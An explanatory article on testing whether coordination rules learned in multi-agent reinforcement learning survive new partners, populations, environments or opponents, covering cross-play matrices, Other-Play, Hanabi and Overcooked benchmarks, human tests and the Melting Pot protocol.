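# Testing whether learned coordination rules hold when partners, populations, environments or opponents change

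## What a learned coordination rule is and what can change around it

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several computer programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes part of its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the outcome. Over many rounds, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. The reward usually depends on the other agents' actions too, so agents that learn together adapt to one another. For example, they take turns at a bottleneck or divide a job between them. A coordination rule is a learned way of choosing actions that brings more reward because other agents act in a matching way. Researchers test whether such rules still work when the other agents or the surroundings differ from those in training.

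*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes a manufacturer of self-driving cars that has to build a fleet without knowing who else will be on the road. Its cars may be a small minority among human drivers and competitors' vehicles, or they may sell so well that they become most of the traffic. The share could even change from day to day, for instance when a competitor recalls its cars. *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (Pal, Philion and colleagues, 2020) studies how coordination rules such as obeying signals and keeping to lanes can emerge when simulated cars learn only to reach their destinations quickly without colliding.

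A convention is a coordination rule that is one of several equally good ones. Keeping left, for example, is as safe as keeping right, provided that everyone does it. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) points out that cars that learn to drive in a simulator may avoid every crash there and still drive on the wrong side of the road for the society they enter. Conventions can also be subtler. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players cannot see their own cards and rely on hints from their partners, and players who share a convention can treat a hint about one card as advice about another. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) describes conventions as regularities that give an action a meaning beyond its direct effect.

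### The game and its notation

The standard model of such a situation is the partially observable stochastic game, which Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) set out in full in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The game has $n$ players. At each time step $t$, the world is in a state $s^t$, which at a crossroads would include the position and speed of every car and the colour of the lights. Player $i$ sees the state only through an observation $o_i^t$, such as the view from its cameras, and picks an action $a_i^t$, such as braking. The players' actions together form the joint action $a^t$. The state and the joint action determine the probability of each possible next state, $T(s^{t+1} \mid s^t, a^t)$. Each player then receives its own reward $r_i^t$, which depends on the state, the joint action and the next state.

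A policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability that player $i$ takes action $a_i$ after the history $h_i$ of everything it has observed so far. The symbol $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all the other players. What player $i$ can expect to earn in a game $M$ is its expected return:

$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}; M) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_i^0 + \gamma r_i^1 + \gamma^2 r_i^2 + \dots\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, gives later rewards less weight when it is below 1, and the expectation averages over chance in the environment and in the policies. The left-hand side matters most here because a policy's return is defined only for a particular set of other players and a particular game.

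### Three types of game, and the best response

Games fall into three types according to how the players' rewards relate. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) takes this classification from Thomas Schelling's 1960 work. In each example below, two players choose once, at the same time, and the payoffs come from the textbook by Albrecht and colleagues.

| Type | Rewards | Example |
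|---|---|---|
| Shared-reward | Identical for all players | Coordination game: 10 each if both choose A or both choose B, otherwise 0 |
| Zero-sum | Sum to zero | Rock-paper-scissors: +1 for the winner, −1 for the loser, 0 for a draw |
| Mixed-motive | Partly aligned, partly opposed | Prisoner's Dilemma: −1 each if both cooperate, −3 each if both defect; a lone defector gets 0 and the other player −5 |

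Traffic is mostly mixed-motive. No driver gains from a crash, but each would rather go first.

A best response is a policy that earns the most against given policies of the others:

$$BR_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}; M)$$

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best response to both a cooperator (a payoff of 0 instead of −1) and a defector (−3 instead of −5), so a player should defect whoever the partner is. In the coordination game, the best response changes from A to B when the partner switches from A to B. Much of the trouble with unfamiliar agents comes from games like this, where the best action depends on what the partner does.

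Players' policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the others. The coordination game has three equilibria: both players choose A, both choose B, or both choose by tossing a fair coin, which earns them 5 on average. Lerer and Peysakhovich define a convention as one of several equilibria in a coordination game, and call two conventions incompatible if a player following one is not in equilibrium with partners following the other. A and B are incompatible in this game, since a player who has learned A and a player who has learned B earn nothing together.

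Some coordination rules are better than their alternatives, so they are not conventions. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 2 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3. Hunting the stag is the better choice only if the partner does the same. A stranger can therefore break the rule just by being cautious, without having learned an equally good alternative.

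### Why self-play fits rules to the training partners

In self-play, agents learn from games with copies of themselves or with a fixed group of training partners. The textbook by Albrecht and colleagues separates two uses of the term, one for agents that share a learning algorithm but may each have their own policy, and the other for a single policy that trains against itself. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes self-play in a two-player, shared-reward game as a search for the pair of policies with the highest joint return, $\max_{\pi_1, \pi_2} U(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. This objective has no term $U(\pi_1, \pi_2')$ for the policy $\pi_2'$ of a partner from outside training, so neither form of self-play penalizes a policy that would earn nothing with every such partner.

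In the coordination game, an arbitrary early choice can become permanent. Suppose that early in training player 2 happens to choose A with probability 0.55. Player 1 then scores 5.5 on average from A and 4.5 from B, and shifts towards A. This makes A better for player 2 as well, and both players eventually settle on A. Had player 2 started at 0.45, the same algorithm would have led them to B. Both runs end with a training score of 10, so we can't tell from the scores that a player from one run would score 0 with a player from the other.

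In longer games, agents also gather data only from the situations their joint behaviour leads to, apart from those reached through random exploratory moves. A car whose training partners all keep right rarely meets an oncoming car in its own lane, so training does little to shape its reaction. A stranger who does not follow the rule therefore fails to coordinate with the agent and also takes it into situations where it has hardly any experience.

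Unlike in coordination games, a policy that has fully converged in self-play in a two-player zero-sum game is also safe against strangers. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that every equilibrium in such a game consists of policies that secure the best guaranteed result against any opponent. This guarantee does not extend to games with more players or to training that stops short of equilibrium. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, add that a zero-sum opponent gains by attacking a weakness, which gives the agent a reason to repair it, whereas a partner with a shared reward loses by exposing a weakness, so it learns to avoid it and the weakness remains.

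### Four kinds of change

An agent's *partners* can change while the game stays the same. The new partners learned elsewhere, but their interests still overlap with the agent's. Hu, Lerer and colleagues give the example of autonomous vehicles from several firms that meet in traffic every day although the firms never coordinated their designs. In symbols, $\pi_{-i}$ becomes $\pi_{-i}'$ while $M$ does not change. The usual test is cross-play, which pairs separately trained agents.

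*A different mix of agents.* The proportions of different agents can change. Suppose a fleet of cars has learned to leave gaps for merging cars, which helps the fleet because other cars leave gaps in return. If the fleet makes up 95 of every 100 cars, its cars will mostly be let in too. If it makes up only 5, they may keep giving way and rarely be let in. But a habit that is harmless in a few cars can clog a road when all of them have it, so Leibo and colleagues also ask what would happen if everyone followed a given policy. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) links tests of this kind to the question in evolutionary game theory of whether a population's behaviour survives the arrival of a few mutants. The agents being tested are the majority in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode.

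*The environment or the number of agents can change.* *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot, which has to help many people in many homes. A division of labour that suits one kitchen, with one robot at the sink and the other at the stove, may block the only passage in another. Albrecht and colleagues calculate that three agents with six actions each have 216 joint actions, while five agents have 7,776. Agents that trained in a group of three have therefore encountered only a small fraction of what a group of five can do. A policy is a function from particular observations to particular actions, and Leibo and colleagues note that it cannot carry over to a game in which those sets differ. A test can therefore change the environment only if the agents' sensors and controls stay the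 same.

*A different opponent.* Suppose an agent's training in rock-paper-scissors stopped early and left it playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. On average, it breaks even against a copy of itself and against an opponent who picks at random. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, gaining an average of 0.25 a round. This opponent differs from a mere stranger because somebody picked it for the damage it does. An adversarial policy results from automating that choice by training a second agent solely to make the first one do badly.

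### New agents are a new environment

The line between changing the agents and changing the environment is less sharp than the list suggests. From where one player stands, the others are part of the world's machinery. If every player sees the full state and acts on it independently, the probabilities that player $i$ faces are, following Albrecht and colleagues,

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

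In words, this is an average over every combination of actions the others might choose, weighted by how likely their policies make each one. Suppose a car signals and edges towards a gap, and merges if the neighbouring driver makes room. Its training partners make room nine times in ten, but strangers do so only three times in ten. The road, the car and the laws of motion are unchanged, yet the same action in the same state succeeds a third as often with strangers.

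Leibo and colleagues build their test suite, Melting Pot, on this fact. They call the environment and its rules, without the agents, the substrate. Filling some of the $n$ player slots with fixed background players leaves a smaller game for the remaining players, so each new background population provides a new test without requiring a new substrate. A background player with a fixed policy can still change its behaviour in response to past events, as with a driver who yields only to cars that yielded earlier. The smaller game may therefore depend on background players' memories, which the tested agent cannot see.

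Newcomers also change the environment for the agents already there. Leibo and colleagues propose measuring the returns of these background players too, to detect a fleet that does well at the expense of everyone else on the road.

Even so, if a robot fails in a new home with a new person, the score alone cannot show whether the floor plan or the person's habits caused the failure. Varying agents and surroundings separately can show which one did.

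### What a test allows and what it asks

A test must specify how much the agent may learn about its new circumstances. In a zero-shot test, it gets no further training. Hu, Lerer and colleagues describe a setting with no time to update the trained policy. They also assume that the partner's designers prepared it to meet strangers, which makes the task easier than coordinating with any possible partner. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines the related field of ad hoc teamwork as collaboration with new teammates without prior coordination. Agents in this field typically learn about their teammates during play.

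Several arrangements lie in between. Lerer and Peysakhovich let the learner see a small sample of the behaviour of the group it will join. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, supply conventions in ordinary language, reasoning that people often agree on conventions beforehand without having practised together. Even in a zero-shot test, a frozen policy can adjust to what it has just seen if it takes the whole history as input, so a car that has watched three others keep left may keep left as well. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, complain that claims of generalisation often leave open whether a policy succeeded zero-shot, by using context, or after fine-tuning or retraining. A score alone does not distinguish these very different achievements.

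A test must also settle which partners or opponents count, and how. An average-case question concerns the expected return over a distribution $P$ of other agents, and a worst-case question concerns the lowest return over a set $Q$ of them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{-i} \sim P}\left[U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}; M)\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{\pi_{-i} \in Q} U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}; M)$$

The average and the worst case can rank the same policies in opposite orders. Suppose there are ten equally common types of partner. One policy earns 10 with nine types and 0 with the tenth, while another earns 7 with every type. The first policy has the higher average, 9 against 7, but the lower worst case, 0 against 7. The average depends heavily on the choice of $P$. If the tenth type made up four fifths of the population, the first policy's average would fall to 2. The worst case depends just as heavily on $Q$.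 In a shared-reward game, if $Q$ includes every conceivable partner, it includes one that never does anything useful, and the best and worst policies may score the same with that partner.

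## Pairing agents with partners they did not train with

### The cross-play matrix

Researchers can use a simple experiment to detect private conventions, which self-play scores cannot reveal. They run the same training several times and then pair agents from different runs. Each run starts from its own random seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices, such as the neural network's starting weights and the exploratory moves. In a two-player game with shared rewards, run $i$ produces a pair of policies, $\pi_i^1$ for the first player and $\pi_i^2$ for the second. The researchers have the first player from run $i$ play many games with the second player from run $j$ and enter their average return in row $i$, column $j$ of a table called the cross-play matrix. The diagonal holds the scores of partners that trained together, and every other cell holds the score of two agents from different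 runs.

For $S$ runs, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, summarize the matrix with the average of the diagonal and the average of the rest:

$$\overline{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} U(\pi_i^1, \pi_i^2) \qquad \overline{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} U(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2)$$

The difference $\overline{SP} - \overline{XP}$ is the self-play–cross-play gap. A large gap means the agents rely on something that their training partners have learned but new partners have not.

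The lever game of Hu and colleagues is about the simplest case. Two players who cannot communicate each pick one of ten levers. If both pick the same lever, nine of the levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. If they pick different levers, they get nothing. Self-play settles on one of the nine better levers, because any of them beats the tenth as long as the partner follows. Suppose that three runs settle on levers 4, 7 and 4:

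| | Player 2 from run A (lever 4) | Player 2 from run B (lever 7) | Player 2 from run C (lever 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 from run A (lever 4) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 1 from run B (lever 7) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 from run C (lever 4) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Average self-play is 1, average cross-play is 2/6, or 0.33, and the gap is 0.67. Three runs are too few to estimate the gap reliably, though, since A and C agree only by luck. Agents from different runs match one time in nine on average, so over many runs average cross-play approaches 0.11 and the gap approaches 0.89. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports that a gap also occurs without trial-and-error learning, among language models that wrote their policies as code without any training on the game.

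A small gap does not by itself mean that agents coordinate well. Two agents that pick among all ten levers at random score 0.099 on average with each other and with any other random picker, so their gap is zero. Something similar happens in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and must load onions into a pot, cook soup and serve it. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods in a kitchen called Counter Circuit. One older method scored 87 in self-play and 83 in cross-play, a gap of 4. The paper's own method had a larger gap of 78, but it scored 246 in self-play and 168 in cross-play, about twice the older method's cross-play score.

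### Other-Play

In the lever game, the sensible choice with a stranger is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that the rules single out. Hu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a training method called Other-Play. It starts from the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but no symmetry moves the tenth lever, because its payoff is different. If $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, Other-Play looks for the policies that do best when a random relabelling scrambles the partner's choices:

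$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[U(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

Suppose both players pick the 0.9 lever with probability $p$ and otherwise pick a favourite among the nine. After relabelling, the partner's favourite is equally likely to be any of the nine, so the expected return is

$$0.9\,p^2 + \tfrac{1}{9}(1-p)^2$$

This equals 0.11 at $p = 0$ and reaches its maximum, 0.9, at $p = 1$. Other-Play therefore chooses the 0.9 lever every time, which self-play that maximizes the team's score would never do. It scores 0.1 points less with the training partner but 0.79 more with a stranger who follows the same method.

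Hu and colleagues change only one part of the training algorithm, giving each agent its own random relabelling at the start of every training game. What one agent sees as lever 4 may be lever 7 to the other, so a preference for "lever 4" no longer helps them meet. They also prove that when all designers use Other-Play, none of them gains by switching to another learning rule, and that no other equilibrium among learning rules yields a higher return. The proof assumes that the labels carry no meaning the designers share. People often share such meanings, which can help in the old puzzle of two friends who lose each other in New York and must guess where to meet.

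The first large test used the card game Hanabi. A team scores up to 25 points, and three mistakes end the game. Permuting the five colours leaves Hanabi unchanged, so Hu and colleagues used these permutations as the symmetries. Their base algorithm was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest learning method for the game. They trained 12 agents for each version, using three seeds for each of four network designs, and played 10,000 games for every cell of the matrix.

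| Training method | Average self-play | Average cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are within 0.2 points of each other, but the cross-play scores differ by almost 20. Hu and colleagues found out why by looking at how the agents reacted to each other's hints. One SAD agent hinted a certain colour to make its partner discard the first card, but an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

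Colour symmetry is only one factor in cross-play. The card-prediction task, in which an agent also learns to predict whether each of its cards is safe to play or discard, does not involve relabelling, yet it raised cross-play more than Other-Play did. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards. Other-Play also allows codes that treat all colours alike. One of their Other-Play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are permuted. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), a later extension, addresses this in Hanabi by learning a wider class of transformations than relabellings.

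In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) train agents without a list of symmetries. They use independent PPO, a standard method in which each agent learns on its own and treats the others as part of its environment. Such training usually includes an entropy bonus, a small reward for unpredictable choices. They prove that, for policies stored as a table, a large enough bonus leads idealized training to the same policy from every starting point. After training, they make each agent always take its most likely action, which often recovers the points lost to randomness.

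Their smallest example is a game with three actions. The first two give a reward of 2 if the players match and −2 if one picks the first and the other the second, while the third gives 1 whatever the partner does. Self-play agents choose one of the first two actions and average 0 with strangers. With a bonus weight of 1.2, all the trained agents chose the safe third action. In Hanabi, a weight of 0.05 was enough for near-perfect cross-play between seeds, better than every specialized method before it. But in the Yokai Learning Environment, a newer cooperative benchmark, a bonus strong enough to make all seeds agree also made them play extremely poorly. These results mean that a gap measured for "independent PPO" may be due as much to the bonus weight as to the algorithm.

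### Other implementations of the same method

Two companies that adopt Other-Play will still write their own code, and a published description leaves many details open. Cross-play between seeds of one program has long been the usual way to evaluate such methods, but it does not test the effect of differences in code. Wolski and colleagues therefore varied the program itself. They trained Other-Play agents with independent PPO in the Yokai environment, starting from three kinds of neural network and two weights for the entropy bonus. They then changed details that programmers might plausibly handle differently, such as the initial network weights, the number of layers, the learning-rate schedule and the limits on how far one update can change the network.

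This produced 22 implementations with eight seeds each, for a total of 176 policies. Wolski and colleagues discarded the 11 implementations that averaged less than 5 points in self-play, because players who are bad at the game do badly with anyone. Among the other 11, changing the implementation made no detectable difference. Policies that had not trained together scored 4.89 on average (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) when they came from the same implementation and 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94) when they came from different ones.

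This result is reassuring for the many studies that varied only the seed, but it covers just one game, one base algorithm and one coordination method, because training a single seed took up to nine hours on a graphics processor. One team produced all the variants and chose which details to vary. Independent teams might interpret an ambiguous description in ways that team did not consider. The first interval is also more than half a point wide, so the experiment could have missed a small loss.

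The study also corrects the practice of treating scores from pairs of seeds as independent. Eight seeds form 28 pairs but provide only eight independent training runs, and one bad run lowers seven of the 28 scores. A standard error that ignores this overlap gives confidence intervals that are too narrow. If a pair's score is the average of its two runs' abilities, for example, the usual formula gives an interval about a third as wide as it should be. The average of the 28 scores is still a fair estimate.

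Wolski and colleagues follow Forkel and colleagues in using each seed in only one pairing per implementation. Eight seeds then give four pairs that share no training run, so the usual formula applies. Shared seeds were a practical problem in their data. In one implementation, three of the eight seeds were noticeably weaker than the others, and 18 of the 28 possible pairs include at least one of those three. Cross-play scores also tended to fall into separate clusters rather than around a single average, so an experiment with few seeds can miss a cluster.

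### Other algorithms and held-out partners

Agents trained by the same method may share habits that come from the method. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, tested for this in two-player Hanabi by also pairing agents with 40 partners trained with four ordinary self-play algorithms. Their own agents, which had trained with a varied population of partners, scored 20.77 with agents trained by the same method from other random seeds and 15.95 with the 40 outside partners. Other-Play agents scored 14.94 and 13.48 in the same two tests.

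Scores fell the most for off-belief learning, a method that trains agents to read a partner's earlier moves as if a simple fixed policy had made them, so that private codes have little chance to form. Its agents scored 23.80 with their own kind and 3.80 with the outsiders. Hui and colleagues conclude that off-belief learning lacks genuine ability to coordinate with strangers. But Hu and colleagues assume that both sides are prepared to meet strangers, and these outsiders were not. Hui and colleagues also noticed that some outsiders were easy for different methods to work with and others were consistently hard, so the average score depends on which outsiders are included. They recommend reporting both scores, since neither pool represents all possible strangers.

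Researchers can choose test partners for their behaviour, rather than taking whatever partners an algorithm produces, and keep them out of training. *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) does this in four cooperative games. A language model describes different styles of play in words and then writes each style as a program. A learning agent trains with four of these programs. It then plays with four other partners per game, which the researchers specified in advance without using a language model. In Overcooked, each test partner does only part of the job, and the agent has to notice what is missing and do the rest.

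Agents trained with POPGEN had the highest average score in all four games and were the best choice for 14 of the 16 test partners. The two exceptions were both in Overcooked, where the strongest competing method was CoMeDi. CoMeDi trains partners to score badly with one another so that they adopt different conventions. It needs a safeguard because such partners may otherwise learn to sabotage the game.

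| Test partner in Overcooked | Agent trained with POPGEN | Agent trained with CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|
| Only loads the pot | 36 | 11 |
| Loads the pot and starts it | 341 | 81 |
| Fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 141 |
| Waits for the soup and serves | 53 | 112 |
| Average | 121 | 86 |

The POPGEN agent's average depends heavily on one partner, which supplies about 70% of its total. Without that partner, its average would be 47 and CoMeDi's would be 88, reversing the ranking. Teiletche and colleagues therefore also report each agent's score with its worst partner. POPGEN led on this measure in all four games. In Overcooked, it scored 31 to CoMeDi's 11, but with a standard deviation of 45 across runs. A low score can also mean that no agent could do well with that partner, so some researchers compare each score with the best one achievable with the same partner.

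The older methods did much worse. In Overcooked, agents trained with a population of self-play partners scored 0 with their worst test partner. Part of the reason may be lack of skill rather than incompatible conventions. Teiletche and colleagues examined 20 of the self-play policies, each paired with itself, and for every one, serving soup rounded to 0% of the recorded task steps. An agent that trains with such partners gets little practice at completing the task.

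They also found that cross-play between seeds can give false reassurance. They trained five groups of four self-play policies on a game where two agents must meet at any one of four equally good landmarks. Chance alone should spread the policies over several landmarks, but the groups covered only 2.8 of the four on average. In one group, all four policies usually went to the western landmark. A cross-play matrix for this group would show only a small gap, but these agents would score almost nothing with a partner who always went east.

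### Imitations of people and real people

Tests with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat, so researchers often use programs that imitate people. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built such programs for Hanabi from more than 147,000 games on the website hanab.live. They first trained networks to predict a human player's next move from everything that player had seen. With this training alone, two networks lost all their lives and scored 0 in 11% and 18% of their two-player games, because they soon reached situations that were missing from the data. The researchers then trained the networks further by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the imitated style. After that, no more than 0.1% of two-player games ended with a score of 0.

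The finished stand-ins still predicted 63% of human moves correctly in two-player games. They gave hints in 45% and 48% of the turns when they could, compared with 47% for people. These checks support the claim that the stand-ins play like the people in the data, who all followed a family of conventions popular on that website. They are weaker evidence that the stand-ins play like beginners or groups with other habits. Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the stand-ins in games with people.

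To stop entrants from tuning their agents to the stand-ins, the organizers keep them on a server. Each entrant registers the experiment beforehand and gets 1,000 games. Entrants may also learn from 3,079 released human games. In the first two-player results, two stand-ins playing together averaged 22.76, and the entries scored as follows:

| Method | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 22 |
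| Best response to an imitation of people | 19.41 | 20 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Independent PPO in self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| Imitation of people alone | 2.12 | 0 |

Off-belief learning ranked first without using any human data, although it was the method that collapsed with the 40 outsiders of Hui and colleagues. Both results can be right because the stand-ins follow conventions that many people share and can interpret, while the outsiders use codes that two networks developed between themselves. A claim that a method "coordinates with strangers" therefore means little unless it specifies which strangers. Pure imitation, in the bottom row, predicted human moves better than any other entry but was the worst partner, because predicting a move in a familiar position does not help an agent recover in an unfamiliar one. The difference between Other-Play's average and its median shows that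 it usually did well but sometimes scored 0, the score for a game with three mistakes.

Testing agents with people can reveal failures that testing them with agents from other seeds does not. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent, without telling them anything about either. To reduce the role of luck, both agents played the same set of decks, and the order varied between players. The self-play agent had scored 23.99 with its training partner and 20.99 with agents from other seeds, but it scored only 9.15 with people, and 85% of its games with them ended early through mistakes. The Other-Play agent scored 15.75 with people, and 45% of its games ended early. It did better than the self-play agent on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. Hu and colleagues let teams keep their points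 after a third mistake, so these scores are not comparable with those of the Hanabi challenge.

The human players' skill also matters. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes Hanabi games in which players met strangers under random usernames. The agents waited a plausible time before each move so that their speed would not identify them. Two agents built with human data scored higher overall than human experts with more than 500 hours of experience. But the agents tended to do better with non-experts, while experts had a clear lead when they played with other experts. The groups were small, so this is only a trend. Still, it suggests that a single average over all human players can hide differences like those the Overcooked table shows for scripted partners.

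People can also judge the collaboration itself. Kang and colleagues had 40 participants play one-minute games of Overcooked without knowing which method had trained their partner. The researchers' method trains an agent with partners that must avoid certain situations and therefore find other ways to do the job. This agent scored highest in all five kitchens, ahead of rivals including one trained across many kitchen layouts. It also caused the fewest collisions per delivery and got participants' best ratings for smooth teamwork. These measures can reveal whether an agent helps its partner or pushes past them to deliver soup, which a delivery count alone would not show.

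### When plain independent learning is enough

Not every study finds that ordinary training fails with new partners. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) trained two drones to catch moving targets and two observers to help find them, all with independent PPO. In each test episode, they replaced the policy of one randomly chosen agent with a policy trained by DDQN, a quite different learning algorithm. The average reward was 125 with the training partners and 129 with the replacement. A more elaborate method, which rotated partners from several algorithms during training, averaged 153 and 175 in the same two conditions. It needed three times as many training steps, and the scores varied too much for its lead to be statistically significant.

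LeRoy and Kolb suggest that independent learners avoid private conventions because their partners keep changing throughout training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues used the same kind of learning and found very large gaps. In their four-agent game, the agents start in the same cell of a small grid and must reach four different destinations. There are $4! = 24$ equally good ways to assign the destinations, and each training run can settle on a different one.

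| Task (Kang and colleagues, independent PPO) | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents, four destinations | 990 | 77 |
| Overcooked: Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 |
| Overcooked: Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 |
| Overcooked: Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 |
| Overcooked: Cramped Room | 253 | 187 |

The drone task depends much less on convention. A drone and an observer have different abilities, so they never need to settle which of them will do the catching. But fixed roles are not enough by themselves. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the two cooks and each can reach only some of what they need, yet performance still collapses in cross-play. The cooks have to hand things over, and they may have learned different habits about where and when to do it. Observers and drones need no such habit, because the game automatically shows nearby drones any target an observer spots.

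The test was also fairly easy, because three of the four agents were still partners from training and the newcomer came from the only unfamiliar algorithm that LeRoy and Kolb tried. The standard deviations of the rewards, 142 with the training partners and 154 with the newcomer, were larger than the averages, so a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed. A harder test would replace three of the four agents with policies from several algorithms and compare the result with a task in which drones and observers had to invent their own signals.

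## Placing agents in an unfamiliar population

LeRoy and Kolb replaced one agent in a team of four. In a larger group, the number of unfamiliar agents also matters, as it did for the cars that leave gaps for others.

### How common a strategy must be

A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma gives a numerical example of the effect. In each round, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. After each round, the same two players play again with probability 0.8, so a match lasts 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 rounds on average. Some players always defect. The others use tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

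| Average total for | Against tit-for-tat | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 5 × 2 = 10 | 0 + 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Defector | 3 + 4 × 1 = 7 | 5 × 1 = 5 |

Suppose that a share $p$ of the population uses tit-for-tat and that players meet at random. The two strategies then earn, on average,

$$\text{tit-for-tat: } 10p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 6p \qquad\quad \text{defector: } 7p + 5(1-p) = 5 + 2p$$

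Tit-for-tat earns more than defectors when it makes up more than a quarter of the population ($4p > 1$). At 10% of the population, it earns 4.6 and defectors earn 5.2, while at 90% it earns 9.4 and they earn 6.8. In evolutionary models, where the strategy that earns more becomes more common, tit-for-tat would die out if it started below a quarter of the population and take over if it started above.

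The threshold depends on how long players stay together. If the chance of another round is $\delta$, the same calculation gives a threshold of $(1-\delta)/\delta$, which is one ninth for $\delta = 0.9$ and two thirds for $\delta = 0.6$. When $\delta$ is 0.5 or below, no share is large enough.

Now suppose that partners change after every round and their past moves are unknown. Tit-for-tat has no previous move to copy, so it always cooperates. It earns $2p$ a round, while a defector earns $3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$. Tit-for-tat is now 1 point a round behind, whatever share of the population uses it. A population that learned to cooperate through reciprocity can therefore lose the benefit when the pattern of meetings changes, even though the payoffs stay the same.

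### The Melting Pot protocol

Melting Pot, the test suite of Leibo and colleagues, tests trained agents both as the majority and as the minority. A test has four steps:

1. Developers train agents on a substrate with $N$ player slots. They may use the substrate as much as they like, and during training they may even show agents one another's rewards and observations. The result is a focal population $f$, which is a probability distribution over policies.
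2. They freeze the policies, so the test is zero-shot.
3. The testers put focal agents in some of the slots and fill the rest from a background population $g$ that the focal agents have never met. A substrate together with a background population is a scenario, and nobody may train on it.
4. The testers run many episodes and average the returns of the focal agents only.

The resulting score is the focal per-capita return:

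$$\bar{R}(f \mid M, c, g) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \, \mathbb{E}\left[U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}; M)\right]$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if slot $i$ holds a focal agent and 0 if it holds a background agent, and $m$ is the number of focal agents. Each focal policy comes from $f$ and each background policy from $g$. $U_i$ is player $i$'s expected total undiscounted reward. If two focal agents earn 12 and 8 while six background agents earn 20 each, the score is 10.

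The testers draw each focal policy independently, which puts populations of specialists at a disadvantage. Suppose a kitchen needs a cook and a server, and training has produced one specialist of each. Half of all independent draws for the two slots then give two cooks or two servers. Agents can still succeed by dividing the labour, but they have to work out who does what during the episode.

Resident mode, with the focal agents in the majority, usually shows whether their cooperation survives a few strangers. In visitor mode, they are in the minority and may have to fit in with the majority's habits. Leibo and colleagues add a universalization mode, in which the testers draw one policy from $f$ and put a copy of it in every slot to see what happens if everyone behaves that way. Because this mode has no background agents, it does not test generalization, but it helps to diagnose failures.

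In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a 0.8 chance of another round, the modes give very different impressions of the same strategy:

| Focal agents | Background agents | Universalization | Resident mode (90% focal) | Visitor mode (10% focal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Defectors | 10 | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| Defectors | Tit-for-tat | 5 | 5.2 | 6.8 |

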